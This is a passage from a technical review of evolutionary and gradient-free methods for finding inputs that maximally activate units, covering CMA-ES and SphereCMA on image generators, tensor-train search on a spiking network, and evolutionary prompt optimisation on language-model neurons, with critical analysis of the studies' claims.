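which gives 61% for the first component and 89% for the first five together. Each random step is nearly at right angles to all the earlier ones, so codes from neighbouring generations are close together and codes from distant generations are far apart. The main components mostly reflect this ordering in time.

Wang and Ponce found the same waves in Rose and colleagues' 264 monkey experiments and in control runs where the scores were random. This shows that most of the centre's movement is indistinguishable from random wandering, so the waves are not evidence that the scores guided the search well.

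The length of the codes gives a better idea of how much. Late in a run, the step size is about 2.31, so a sample lies about $2.31 \times \sqrt{4096} = 148$ from the centre. Weighted averaging divides random displacements by $\sqrt{11.3}$, which leaves a move of about 44 per generation. If 75 such moves are all at right angles, the centre ends up $44\sqrt{75} = 381$ from the origin. The simulated searches for AlexNet units ended at 395 on average, and the searches driven by noise ended at 391. (Both exceed 381 partly because the step size is larger at the start.)

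The difference of four is statistically significant ($p = 1.7 \times 10^{-7}$) but tiny. If the guided part of the movement adds up to a single straight displacement at right angles to the wandering, a displacement of about 55 would account for the whole difference. This rough estimate suggests that a small, consistent drift within a much larger random movement was enough to find images that activate the units strongly.

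### Moving where the image changes

The wandering does less harm than its size suggests, because most directions in the code space have little effect on the image, as Wang and Ponce found in their earlier study of image generators. They also computed a matrix $H$ for which $v^{\top} H v$ measures how much a small move $v$ changes the image. The eigenvectors of $H$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that change the image most. These directions are similar throughout the code space, so one averaged matrix can serve for every search.

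Wang and Ponce measured how far the centre had moved along each eigenvector by the end of each of 1,050 simulated searches. It had typically moved further along the top 800 eigenvectors than along the others. Within those 800, the average distance rose with the logarithm of the eigenvalue, with a correlation of 0.74. Cut-offs between 600 and 1,000 directions gave similar results.

This makes sense because a unit can only respond to changes that appear in the image. Selection can push the search the same way repeatedly along directions that visibly change the image, but the search drifts at random along the others because the scores contain no signal there.

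The preference is moderate, however. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for the difference between the two groups of directions was 0.223 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the distances overlapped considerably. A hundred dimensions captured only 18.9% of the variation between the final positions of searches for different units, so the searches did not share a small set of destinations.

In the monkey experiments, the correlation within the top 800 was only 0.32. Random scores alone produced correlations of 0.20 to 0.22, because these searches started from the codes of texture images instead of the origin. The neurons raised the correlation noticeably above that baseline, but by less than the artificial units did.

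This analysis explains how a search with a round cloud of samples can make progress in 4,096 dimensions. It doesn't explain why CMA-ES beats a genetic algorithm, because any successful optimiser has to move in directions that change the image. Wang and Ponce give no corresponding figures for the genetic algorithm, so we don't know whether CMA-ES moves in those directions more efficiently.

### Why longer codes mean smaller steps

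The random movement also has the useful side effect of lengthening the code. In a random walk, the squared distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the code's length grows with the square root of that number. Wang and Ponce found that a straight line fitted the squared length against the number of steps almost perfectly ($r^2 = 0.9985$).

A code's length matters because this generator is close to linear. Doubling a code mainly increases the image's contrast, while changing its direction changes the pattern. A displacement of 148 can change the direction of a short code completely, but it changes that of a code of length 395 much less. The same spread therefore produces very different images early in the search, when codes are short, and fairly similar ones later.

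We can calculate how fast the angle shrinks. Two samples from the same generation share the mean $m_t$ and have independent displacements of length $\sigma\sqrt d$. If the mean has wandered for $t$ generations from the origin at a constant $\sigma$, its squared length is about $t\,\sigma^2 d/\mu_{\text{eff}}$, so the angle $\theta_t$ between the samples satisfies

$$\cos\theta_t \approx \frac{\lVert m_t \rVert^2}{\lVert m_t \rVert^2 + \sigma^2 d} = \frac{t}{t + \mu_{\text{eff}}} .$$

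The step size and the dimension cancel out of the angle. With $\mu_{\text{eff}} = 11.3$, the angle is 1.57 radians (a right angle) at the start, 0.81 after 25 generations and 0.52 after 75. Wang and Ponce measured a fall from 1.57 to 0.50 in CholeskyCMA. Nearly all of the decrease therefore comes from the longer codes, and very little from the drop in $\sigma$ from 3.0 to 2.31.

To check whether the angle was the right thing to measure, they also compared the images within each generation using LPIPS, which measures visual dissimilarity using the features of trained networks. The images kept becoming more alike until the end of the run, and the angle also kept changing until then, whereas $\sigma$ levelled off after about 25 generations.

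The project page, *Develop High-Performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuronal Control*, describes the shrinking angle as automatic step-size tuning and as crucial to the algorithm's performance. The angle does shrink automatically, but not in response to the search's progress. The calculation above assumes random movement throughout, and the code length grew in the same way when the scores were noise. A search that had made no progress after 50 generations would narrow its range of images on the same schedule as one close to a peak.

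The algorithm's step-size control is too slow to make up for this. With Hansen's defaults, the path $p_\sigma$ has a memory of about 309 generations in 4,096 dimensions, four times the length of a run, and the rule can reduce $\sigma$ by at most 0.3% per generation. It also tends to reduce $\sigma$ at first whatever the scores are, because the path starts at zero and is therefore shorter than the length the rule compares it with. Akimoto and Hansen's version of the algorithm corrects for this. CholeskyCMA evidently uses faster constants, since its step size had levelled off by generation 25, but its decrease was also small.

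Longer codes also produce images with more contrast, which usually activate neurons and artificial units more strongly. This effect could matter as much as the angle, and a search that only lengthened its codes might raise the response somewhat. It may also be why RescaledCMA did so badly in the first benchmark. In the formula above, a smaller initial scale leaves the angles unchanged but shortens all the codes, so RescaledCMA's images would have been faint throughout.

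### SphereCMA, step by step

Wang and Ponce built a new optimiser, SphereCMA, to test their account. It keeps every code at a fixed length of 300, so contrast is high from the first generation and the codes can't grow longer, which would shrink the angle. It has no covariance matrix, and a preset schedule controls the angle.

1. Draw random codes of length 300 and score the images.
2. Rank the codes by score. Give the top half weights that decrease with rank, as in CMA-ES, and the others no weight.
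3. Take the weighted average and rescale it to length 300.
4. Move the centre along the arc from its old position towards this average, and go past it by half the distance again.
5. Draw random directions at right angles to the new centre, all equally likely.
6. Rotate the centre by the scheduled angle $\alpha_t$ in each of these directions to get the new codes. If $\hat m$ is the unit vector towards the centre and $\hat v$ is one of the random directions, the new code is $300\,(\hat m \cos\alpha_t + \hat v \sin\alpha_t)$.
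7. Add the centre itself to the new codes, score them all, and return to step 2.

If the scheduled angle is 0.36 radians, the samples are about 0.50 radians from one another, as they were at the end of the CholeskyCMA runs. Averaging cancels most of their random displacements, so the average is about 0.11 radians from the old centre, and the overshoot increases this to about 0.17 radians for the new centre. The centre therefore moves a distance of 50, close to CholeskyCMA's 44.

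Wang and Ponce tried two schedules, one in which the angle decays exponentially and one in which it follows an inverse function of time. They tuned the parameters of both by Bayesian optimisation, then ran both versions on the benchmark they had used to compare CMA-ES with the genetic algorithm. The table shows their layer-by-layer results averaged over the seven layers, with the earlier scores for comparison.

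| Optimiser | No noise | Noise 0.2 | Noise 0.5 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SphereCMA, exponential | 0.860 | 0.527 | 0.400 | 0.596 |
| SphereCMA, inverse | 0.739 | 0.506 | 0.392 | 0.546 |
| CholeskyCMA | 0.726 | 0.518 | 0.424 | 0.556 |
| DiagonalCMA | 0.700 | 0.556 | 0.434 | 0.563 |

The exponential version had the highest overall average, 7% above CholeskyCMA's, but the advantage came almost entirely from the noise-free runs. In those runs it scored 18% higher than CholeskyCMA and came first in all seven layers. At noise 0.2 it scored about the same as the other versions. At noise 0.5 it scored lower than both CholeskyCMA and DiagonalCMA, though only the difference from DiagonalCMA was significant ($p = 0.002$).

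The published table doesn't support the project page's further claim that SphereCMA is the best algorithm across all layers at low noise. At noise 0.2, the exponential version came first only in fc8. These results give laboratories that record from noisy neurons no reason to switch to it.

A narrow schedule could produce this pattern. Small angles late in the run let the search refine a good image when the scores are exact, because even very similar samples can be ranked reliably. Noise makes the ranking of such samples mostly chance, since their true responses are also similar. Wang and Ponce leave open why the original CMA is more resistant to noise, but its wider angle at the end may be part of the reason.

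The scoring could also slightly favour SphereCMA, because it counts only the best image of a run and SphereCMA tests its centre in every generation. Standard CMA-ES tests only samples around its centre, although Hansen notes in his example code that the final centre (the mean) should do better than the best sample.

### The missing ablations

SphereCMA shows that an optimiser can match CMA-ES on this problem without adapting a covariance matrix. CholeskyCMA's condition number of 1.0002 had already left little doubt about this. Wang and Ponce also say that the result confirms their principles as correct and crucial to performance. But SphereCMA applies all of the principles at once, so its success shows that they are enough together and is little evidence of whether the search would fail without any one of them.

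The two versions of SphereCMA differ only in their schedules. Without noise, the exponential version scored 0.860 and the inverse version 0.739, hardly more than CholeskyCMA. The schedule therefore accounts for most of the noise-free gain, since searching on a sphere at high contrast did little better than ordinary CMA-ES when the schedule was less suitable.

To separate the other components, someone would have to change them one at a time. Wang and Ponce report none of the following tests.

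| Change | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Run CMA-ES with $c_1$ and $c_\mu$ set to zero | Covariance adaptation alone |
| Run CMA-ES but rescale the mean to length 300 after every update | Whether the shrinking angle matters |
| Run SphereCMA with a constant angle | Whether any decay is necessary |
| Run SphereCMA at a radius of 100 or 200 | The contribution of contrast |
| Move SphereCMA's centre to the single best code | The contribution of averaging |
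| Run DiagonalCMA with its axes along the eigenvectors of $H$ | Whether tilt explains its weakness in deep layers |
| Rescale the genetic algorithm's codes to length 300 | How much of CMA-ES's lead comes from contrast |

Averaging is probably the component that matters most, and SphereCMA keeps it unchanged. The (1+1) strategy doesn't average, and its poor result in the first benchmark gives some support to this view, but it also differs from CMA-ES in its population and step-size rule. The genetic algorithm doesn't average either, but it may also have produced images with less contrast. Rescaling its codes would be an easy way to check.

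## A portfolio against tensor-train search in a spiking network

CMA-ES succeeded in 4,096 dimensions without learning the shape of the landscape, but with codes of only 128 numbers it has time to learn some of it. *Fast gradient-free activation maximization for neurons in spiking neural networks* (Pospelov, Chertkov and colleagues, 2024) searched codes of that length for images that drive the neurons of a spiking network. It compared an optimiser based on tensor trains, which store very large tables compactly, with a Nevergrad portfolio that includes CMA-ES. The tensor-train searches did as well as the portfolio or 10 to 20% better, and they were three to five times faster. But the paper doesn't report a run of CMA-ES on its own, so the result doesn't show whether a laboratory should use tensor trains or CMA-ES. The study appeared in *Neurocomputing* in 2025, and its software, MANGO, is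 public.

### The spiking target

An ordinary artificial unit computes one activation per image. A spiking neuron runs for a number of time steps, and its score is how often it fires. At each step its membrane potential $U$ keeps a share $\beta$ of its old value, gains the new input $I$, and drops by the threshold $\theta$ if the neuron has just fired:

$$U_{t+1} = \beta U_t + I_{t+1} - \theta S_t, \qquad S_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } U_t > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

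Pospelov and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.9. With a threshold of 1 and a constant input of 0.3, the potential climbs through 0.30, 0.57 and 0.81 to 1.03, so the neuron fires at step 4. It fires again at steps 9, 13 and 17, which makes four spikes in 20 steps. An input of 0.31 also produces four spikes, and an input of 0.2 produces two. If the input stays below 0.1, the neuron never fires, because the leak balances the input before the potential reaches the threshold.

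The response therefore rises in steps, with flat stretches where a better image scores no higher than a worse one. This is a problem for methods that estimate a slope from two nearby codes, since both may produce the same count.

The network, a spiking version of ResNet18, classified 86% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Pospelov and colleagues presented each image unchanged for 20 time steps. They counted the spikes, averaged the counts over feature channels, and scaled the result to between 0 and 1. The averaging lets the score change in smaller increments.

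The comparison of optimisers on this spiking network belongs with the noise-free tests of the other studies. The equation has no random term, the image stays the same from frame to frame, and Pospelov and colleagues didn't vary the noise. They do mention variability between trials, and they averaged 100 repetitions when they analysed which classes the evolved images resembled.

The images came from an SN-GAN, a GAN whose training limits how sharply the output can change with the input. Pospelov and colleagues also tried a VQ-VAE, which builds images from a fixed dictionary of learned parts. Its best images activated the neurons about 50% less than the SN-GAN's in early layers and 5% less in deep ones. In the early layers, the choice of generator therefore mattered more than the choice between the portfolio and tensor trains.

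### How a tensor train stores a distribution

Each of the 128 numbers in a code could take one of 64 values, which allows $64^{128}$, or about $10^{231}$, different codes. No computer could store a separate probability for each. Ivan Oseledets, a member of the team, introduced the tensor-train decomposition in 2011 to make tables of this kind manageable. It replaces the table with one small set of matrices, called a core, for each component of the code. To look up a code, you pick the matrix for each component's value and multiply the matrices together:

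$$P[n_1, n_2, \dots, n_d] = G_1[n_1]\; G_2[n_2] \cdots G_d[n_d].$$

The first core holds row vectors and the last holds column vectors, so the product is a single number. The size of the matrices in between is the rank.

A train of rank 2 for three components, each either 0 or 1, might look like this:

$$G_1[0] = (0.9,\; 0.1), \qquad G_1[1] = (0.1,\; 0.9),$$

$$G_2[0] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_2[1] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix},$$

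$$G_3[0] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_3[1] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries for the codes 000 and 111 are both $0.9^3 + 0.1^3 = 0.73$, and the other six are all 0.09. Dividing by the total of 2 gives probabilities of 36.5% each for 000 and 111 and 4.5% for each of the others.

The tensor train now represents the fact that the components should agree, without favouring 0 or 1. Treating the components as independent, with both values equally likely in each, would lose this information and give every code a probability of 12.5%. A single Gaussian, as in CMA-ES, can't represent two separate peaks either. It can stretch along the line between them, but then most of its samples fall near the middle, and Xiao and Kreiman found that codes halfway between two good ones usually gave weaker responses.

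This small example saves no space, since the cores contain 16 numbers and the full table contains eight. With 30 components, however, the full table would have more than a billion entries, while a train of rank 2 would contain only 232 numbers.

### PROTES, round by round

Batsheva, Chertkov and colleagues (2023), in *PROTES*, turned this representation into an optimiser. The name stands for probabilistic optimisation with tensor sampling, and both Chertkov and Oseledets worked on it before the spiking study. A search goes through these steps:

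1. Fill the cores with random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Draw $K$ codes from the distribution, one component at a time. In the example above, the first component is 0 half the time. After a 0, the second is 0 with a probability of 82%, and after two zeros the third is 0 with a probability of 89%.
3. Generate the images and score them.
4. Keep the $k$ best codes of this round and discard the others.
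5. Change the numbers in the cores slightly so that the $k$ codes become more probable, then return to step 2.

The last step uses gradient ascent but needs no gradient from the neuron. The algorithm differentiates the logarithm of the probability it assigns to a code, which it can compute exactly from the cores. Each number in a core contributes to the probability of many codes, so raising the probability of one good code also raises that of others that share some of its components.

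Batsheva and colleagues motivate the update with REINFORCE, a standard method in reinforcement learning. If $F(x)$ is the reward for code $x$ and $\theta$ stands for all the numbers in the cores, the slope of the average reward is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[F] \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} F(x_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_i).$$

If the reward is 1 for the $k$ best codes and 0 for the rest, the sum contains only those $k$ codes, and following the slope makes them more probable. Batsheva and colleagues start from a reward with a soft threshold just below the best response, then replace it with this one. It is simpler, but it still rewards the $k$ best codes when every code in a round is poor, and the distribution moves towards them.

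*Tensor Network Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* (2024) classes PROTES as an evolutionary algorithm and notes that it chooses its winners only from the latest round. CMA-ES does the same, and both methods use only the ranking of the scores. Unlike CMA-ES, PROTES has no centre to move, so it averages gradually over many rounds by updating its cores.

### The variants tested

Batsheva and colleagues used $K = 100$, $k = 10$ and a rank of 5 for all their problems. Pospelov and colleagues used much smaller rounds. The table's last column gives the number of updates each setting allows in 12,000 evaluations, the upper end of the range they plot in detail.

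| Variant | Codes per round ($K$) | Codes kept ($k$) | Quantised | Updates in 12,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTES as originally tested | 100 | 10 | No | 120 |
| PROTES, spiking study | 10 | 1 | No | 1,200 |
| TT-s | 5 | 1 | Yes | 2,400 |
| TT-b | 25 | 5 | Yes | 480 |

Smaller rounds give the search more chances to adjust, but with $k = 1$ each adjustment depends on a single code. With a noisy neuron, the winner of a round of five or ten would often be chosen by luck. TT-b should be less affected by noise because it keeps five winners, though Pospelov and colleagues didn't test this.

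Quantisation writes each of the 64 values as six binary digits, so a code of 128 numbers becomes 768 digits. Value 40, counting from 0, becomes 101000. The first digit shows only that the value is in the upper half of the range, and the last distinguishes it from its neighbour, 41. The search can therefore find the rough value of a component before the exact one. Without quantisation, a core has a separate matrix for each of the 64 values, and a good result for value 40 has no direct effect on the matrix for value 41.

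Quantisation also reduces the number of parameters to learn, from about 202,000 to 38,000 for a train of rank 5. Both totals exceed the number of images in a run, so the search can't determine every parameter accurately. But it only needs to concentrate probability on a few good codes, and even a train of rank 1 can put all its probability on one code.

Quantisation can also make some small steps harder. The values 31 and 32 are neighbours on the grid, but their binary forms, 011111 and 100000, differ in every digit, so a search that has settled on 31 would have to change six digits together to move up by one. Pospelov and colleagues nevertheless report better results with quantisation than with plain PROTES, but give no figures for the improvement. More recent work with the method, such as *Higher-Order vs. Quadratic Binary Optimization* (2026), also uses binary variables.

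The number of components may limit the method more than the number of values. The original tests used problems with at most 100 components, and Batsheva and colleagues report "numerous technical difficulties" at 1,000 or more. TT-s and TT-b have 768, but quantising the 4,096-dimensional codes of the monkey experiments in the same way would require 24,576 components.

### What the Portfolio does with its budget

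Nevergrad's Portfolio runs CMA-ES, differential evolution and scrambled Hammersley sampling within the same budget, whereas NGOpt chooses an algorithm beforehand. Pospelov and colleagues found that Portfolio beat three single methods from the library, OnePlusOne, NoisyBandit and SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), but they give no scores for these three. OnePlusOne is the (1+1) strategy. NoisyBandit divides its evaluations between new inputs and repeated tests of promising ones. SPSA estimates a slope by changing all components at once, much like the finite differences in the XDream tests.

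Scrambled Hammersley sampling doesn't use scores to choose its points. It spreads them more evenly than random draws, using the digits of each point's number. For a coordinate that uses base 2, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 are written as 1, 10, 11 and 100. Reversing the digits and putting them after "0." gives 0.1, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.001 in binary, or 0.5, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.125 in decimal. Other coordinates use other bases, and scrambling permutes the digits to break up regular patterns. Facebook Research's *Examples* describes the method as fully parallel, meaning it can evaluate all its points at the same time.

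Spreading points evenly is useful when the search space has only a few dimensions. In 128 dimensions, halving each axis already produces about $3 \times 10^{38}$ boxes, so several thousand points leave almost all of them empty. The Hammersley member of the portfolio therefore probably did little better than random search. Its evaluations did not help CMA-ES unless one of them happened to produce the best image of the run.

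Pospelov and colleagues call the Portfolio "a balanced mixture", which suggests equal shares, though they don't state the shares. If the shares are equal, CMA-ES receives 4,000 of 12,000 evaluations. At its default population of 18, it could run for about 220 generations, compared with 670 with the whole budget. The default learning rates would replace 11% of the covariance matrix in the shorter run and 30% in the longer one, so the split would also reduce the advantage CMA-ES should have with short codes.

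The members may also have been a poor match for a grid of 64 values. CMA-ES samples continuous numbers, which have to be converted to grid values, and Pospelov and colleagues don't explain how they did this. In its documentation, Facebook Research recommends another optimiser, PortfolioDiscreteOnePlusOne, for discrete problems that don't require high precision on the parameters. Pospelov and colleagues don't list it among their baselines.

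### Faster in evaluations or in seconds?

Pospelov and colleagues don't say whether their speed figure counts images or computing time. The first version of their paper gives two to four times, and the 2024 revision gives three to five.

The wording of the first version suggests that the speed-up was measured in seconds. After reporting the speed-up, it adds that the tensor methods also required fewer steps to reach a high activation, which would be odd if the speed-up already counted steps.

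The running times that Batsheva and colleagues measured for PROTES make this reading plausible. The table shows how long each method took on a laptop when allowed 10,000 evaluations.

| Type of problem | PROTES | Portfolio | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten standard test functions and four binary problems | 2.2 to 3.3 seconds | 65 to 84 seconds | 20 to 37 |
| Three control problems that require solving a differential equation | 514 to 641 seconds | 698 to 780 seconds | 1.2 to 1.4 |

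PROTES is much faster on the problems that are quick to evaluate, because nearly all the time goes into the optimiser's own calculations and PROTES needs far fewer of them. The methods take nearly the same time on the control problems, where evaluations take up most of it. A speed-up of three to five times lies between these extremes. If the overheads were about the same in the spiking study, this speed-up would correspond to an evaluation time of roughly 1.5 to 3.5 milliseconds per image. The estimate is rough because the hardware and the number of components were different, but it shows that a speed-up of this size could arise without evaluating fewer images.

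This saving would hardly matter in a monkey experiment, since the Portfolio's overhead was only about 7 or 8 milliseconds per image on the problems that were quick to evaluate.

There is less evidence that the tensor methods need fewer evaluations than the Portfolio. Pospelov and colleagues show how activation rose with the number of evaluations for one neuron, unit 0 in the first spiking layer. The tensor methods reached a high activation sooner than the Portfolio, but one neuron isn't enough to tell how many fewer evaluations they typically need. First-layer neurons also respond mostly to colours and simple patterns. In Wang and Ponce's first benchmark, the gap between strong and weak optimisers was smallest in the early layers of a network, so a deeper neuron would have been a more useful test.

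The detailed part of that plot covers 1,000 to 12,000 evaluations. A monkey session typically allows no more than 3,000 images, so the results up to 3,000 evaluations would matter most to a laboratory.

### Does tensor search beat CMA-ES?

Pospelov and colleagues cautiously conclude that tensor methods are better suited to activation maximisation, because these methods outperformed the Portfolio, which includes CMA-ES, and Wang and Ponce had found CMA-ES better than other evolutionary methods for this task. They add that the claim needs further examination.

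The conclusion doesn't follow, because CMA-ES had only part of the Portfolio's budget. Let $T(n)$, $P(n)$ and $C(n)$ be the best activations that the tensor search, the Portfolio and CMA-ES alone reach after $n$ evaluations. With equal shares, the Portfolio does at least as well as CMA-ES on a third of the budget. If the tensor search wins at 12,000 evaluations, then

$$T(12{,}000) > P(12{,}000) \geq C(4{,}000).$$

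This puts no upper limit on $C(12{,}000)$, the value required for a fair comparison. CMA-ES would have to improve by 10 to 20% between 4,000 and 12,000 evaluations to match the tensor methods. Tripling the budget is about 1.6 doublings, so a gain of 6 to 12% per doubling would be enough. Whether it could gain that much depends on how close it already was to a peak. After 31 evaluations per dimension, it may have almost stopped improving, in which case the tensor methods would still lead.

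Splitting the budget matters even more when speed-up is measured in evaluations. Suppose a tensor search reaches some activation after 4,000 images and the Portfolio reaches it after 12,000. If the Portfolio's CMA-ES member found the winning image, it had used only 4,000 of those images, so it would have been as fast as the tensor search if run alone. A speed-up of three to five times over the Portfolio would then shrink to between one and 1.7 times over CMA-ES.

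The 10 to 20% is also hard to interpret because, as Pospelov and colleagues report, the tensor methods and the Portfolio very often converged on the same images, especially in early layers. When they did, their final activations can't have differed much. The larger differences must have come from neurons where the methods found different images, or from runs that stopped before the Portfolio had converged. Both were most likely in deep layers. The latent codes of the best images were about 20% further apart in the last spiking layer than in the first, and Pospelov and colleagues suspect that the budget was too small to find the true optimum for some deeper neurons.

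The earlier PROTES experiments also included covariance matrix adaptation only as a member of the Portfolio, although Batsheva and colleagues list it in their abstract among the methods that PROTES outperforms. They credit PROTES with the best result on 19 of 20 problems. To the two significant figures in their table, PROTES tied with the Portfolio on 11 problems and beat it on seven. The Portfolio failed on the other two, whose constraints Batsheva and colleagues had built into PROTES's starting distribution.

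The repeated runs suggest that PROTES has a real but small advantage over the Portfolio. Batsheva and colleagues ran each method ten times on a knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. With 100,000 evaluations per run, PROTES reached an average value of 3,095 and the Portfolio 3,075, out of a possible 3,103. Both found the exact optimum at least once. But the problem's 50 variables are yes-or-no choices, which a tensor train represents naturally and a Gaussian does not. The components of an image generator's code are continuous, so Pospelov and colleagues had to put them on a grid before PROTES could search them.

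The rest of the spiking study uses the optimisers as tools, for instance to follow how neurons' preferred images change during training. Its appendices contain evolved images and the comparison of generators. A proper test of tensor search against CMA-ES would give both methods the same number of images on a sample of neurons from every layer, including noisy ones. MANGO already runs Nevergrad's optimisers, so adding CMA-ES on its own would take little work.

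## Evolutionary search for text that drives language-model neurons

The image generator accepts any list of numbers, but searches for text have no equivalent. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, has a list of about 50,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{56}$ prompts of 12 tokens. CMA-ES can't search these prompts directly because it relies on averaging, and the average of two tokens isn't a token.

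A language model converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, so an optimiser could search over embeddings and round each result to the nearest token. But Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar warn in *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) that the rounded text may activate the unit only weakly. The tensor-train method PROTES accepts discrete values, but a tensor train of rank 5 would need about 13 million parameters for a 12-token text. Quantisation probably wouldn't help much, since tokens with neighbouring numbers in the vocabulary needn't have related meanings.

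A search over tokens can return any string, whereas an image generator gives every optimiser's images some of the structure of photographs. The highest-scoring strings are often gibberish, and a researcher may learn little from them about what the unit normally responds to.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson and colleagues dealt with both problems in an algorithm called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). It replaces whole tokens, so it never has to round, and it subtracts a penalty for unnatural text from the activation. For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens with activation $f(t)$, the score is

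$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda H(t), \qquad H(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is low when the text is easy to predict. Twelve-token excerpts from the Pile, a large text collection, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues therefore treat text with a cross-entropy below 6 as reasonably normal.

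The weight $\lambda$ determines which prompt scores highest. The table shows four of the prompts that EPO found for one neuron in the second layer of Pythia-12B, with scores calculated from the published activations and perplexities (cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity).

| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting" | −0.05 | 3.75 | −0.42 | −3.80 | −37.5 |
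| "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap" | 2.59 | 4.40 | 2.15 | −1.81 | −41.4 |
| "HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In" | 4.71 | 6.31 | 4.08 | −1.60 | −58.4 |
| "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent" | 6.71 | 11.96 | 5.51 | −5.25 | −112.9 |

The gibberish in the last row wins at the lowest weight, and the most natural prompt, which doesn't activate the neuron at all, wins at the highest. Nobody knows in advance which weight will suit a given neuron, so EPO uses eight of them at once, from 0.1 to 10. The result is a set of prompts along the Pareto frontier, where no prompt can gain activation without losing fluency. A run goes as follows:

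1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, use backpropagation to estimate how the score would change if any other token replaced each current one. Keep the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 children of each prompt, each with one token replaced by a token from those lists.
4. Score all 256 children, and keep the best one for each of the eight weights. The same child may fill several places.
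5. Repeat this 300 times. Every 30 rounds, keep only the prompt that is best under a randomly chosen weight, and rebuild the population from it.

EPO is evolutionary, since it mutates a population and selects among the offspring, but it is not a black-box optimiser because it uses the gradient to narrow roughly 600,000 possible single-token replacements to 6,144. It therefore can't run on a living brain, which doesn't provide one. EPO also scores 76,800 prompts per run, about 25 times as many inputs as a monkey session allows, though this takes only about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

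### EPO against text from a dataset

EPO extends greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for finding prompts that make chatbots produce objectionable text. GCG is the same search with one prompt and no fluency penalty. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with the usual way of interpreting a unit, searching a large text collection for the passages that activate it most, and left a comparison with GCG to later work.

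Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in activation space at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B, then used evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO) to search for text that aligned the model's internal state with each one. EPO's prompts produced stronger alignment than the best passages from 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they counted only the EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the Pile passages produced slightly stronger alignment, although the two distributions were broadly similar.

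EPO did better on a neuron in layer 10 that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". At a cross-entropy of 4, its best prompts gave activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile. Its prompts also showed that the neuron responds to the misspelling "exmaple", which a dataset search would rarely find. But this result took 60 runs, which is more than three hours of computing for one neuron.

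A single search can also be unreliable. In those runs, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 depending on the random starting prompts, so a method that gets more independent starts than its competitor has a large advantage. In Xiao and Kreiman's image searches, by contrast, the random initial codes made little difference. Thompson and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to replacing one token at a time. If an important word consists of two tokens, changing either one alone may spoil the word and keep the search from reaching a better word that requires changing both.

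### Readable text in ContextBench

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compared EPO with GCG on features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a language model's activations using a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Each direction, or feature, ideally corresponds to one concept. The benchmark has 205 features from two models, and the detailed results cover 102 of them, all from Gemma 2 2B. Some features respond to a single token and others to a whole language or style.

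Graham and colleagues also tested two extensions of EPO. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist shows the language model GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation, and adds the model's rewrites to the population. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting freezes the quarter of tokens with the highest activations, along with a random selection of others, and has a second language model fill in the rest. Both can change several tokens together, which addresses the weakness of single replacements.

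EPO ran three times per feature, starting from random pieces of web text. Each run had 150 rounds and a population of eight prompts, each 36 tokens long. GCG used the same program with a population of one. In a separate baseline, GPT-4o wrote texts meant to activate the feature. It was given a description of the feature and its top dataset examples, but not the scores of its own texts.

The table gives the results for the Gemma features. Each activation is the highest for any token in the text, divided by the maximum among the dataset examples. The win rates count only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the target was the average activation over all the tokens.

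| Method | Mean activation, cross-entropy 3–9 | Mean activation, all texts | Share of texts within 3–9 | Beats EPO, highest token | Beats EPO, average over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 3.81 | 86% | 60% | 53.5% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 3.54 | 86% | 57% | 48.5% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 3.33 | 90% | – | – |
| GCG | 2.11 | 2.18 | 41% | 6.3% | 68.4% |
| Dataset examples | 0.85 | 0.80 | 79% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
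| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.68 | 43% | 2.7% | 24.5% |

EPO-Inpainting led on the highest-token target, but its 56% win rate over EPO-Assist has a confidence interval from 46% to 66%, so their order is uncertain. Plain EPO beat GCG on 92% of the features where the two could be compared. On average activation, GCG beat all three versions of EPO, even within the permitted cross-entropy range.

The win rates are more trustworthy than the mean activations. Each feature's scores are divided by the activation of its best dataset example, so no dataset example should score above 1, yet one scored 35. The divisor must have been far too small for at least one feature. Such an error can distort the mean across features without changing which method wins on each one.

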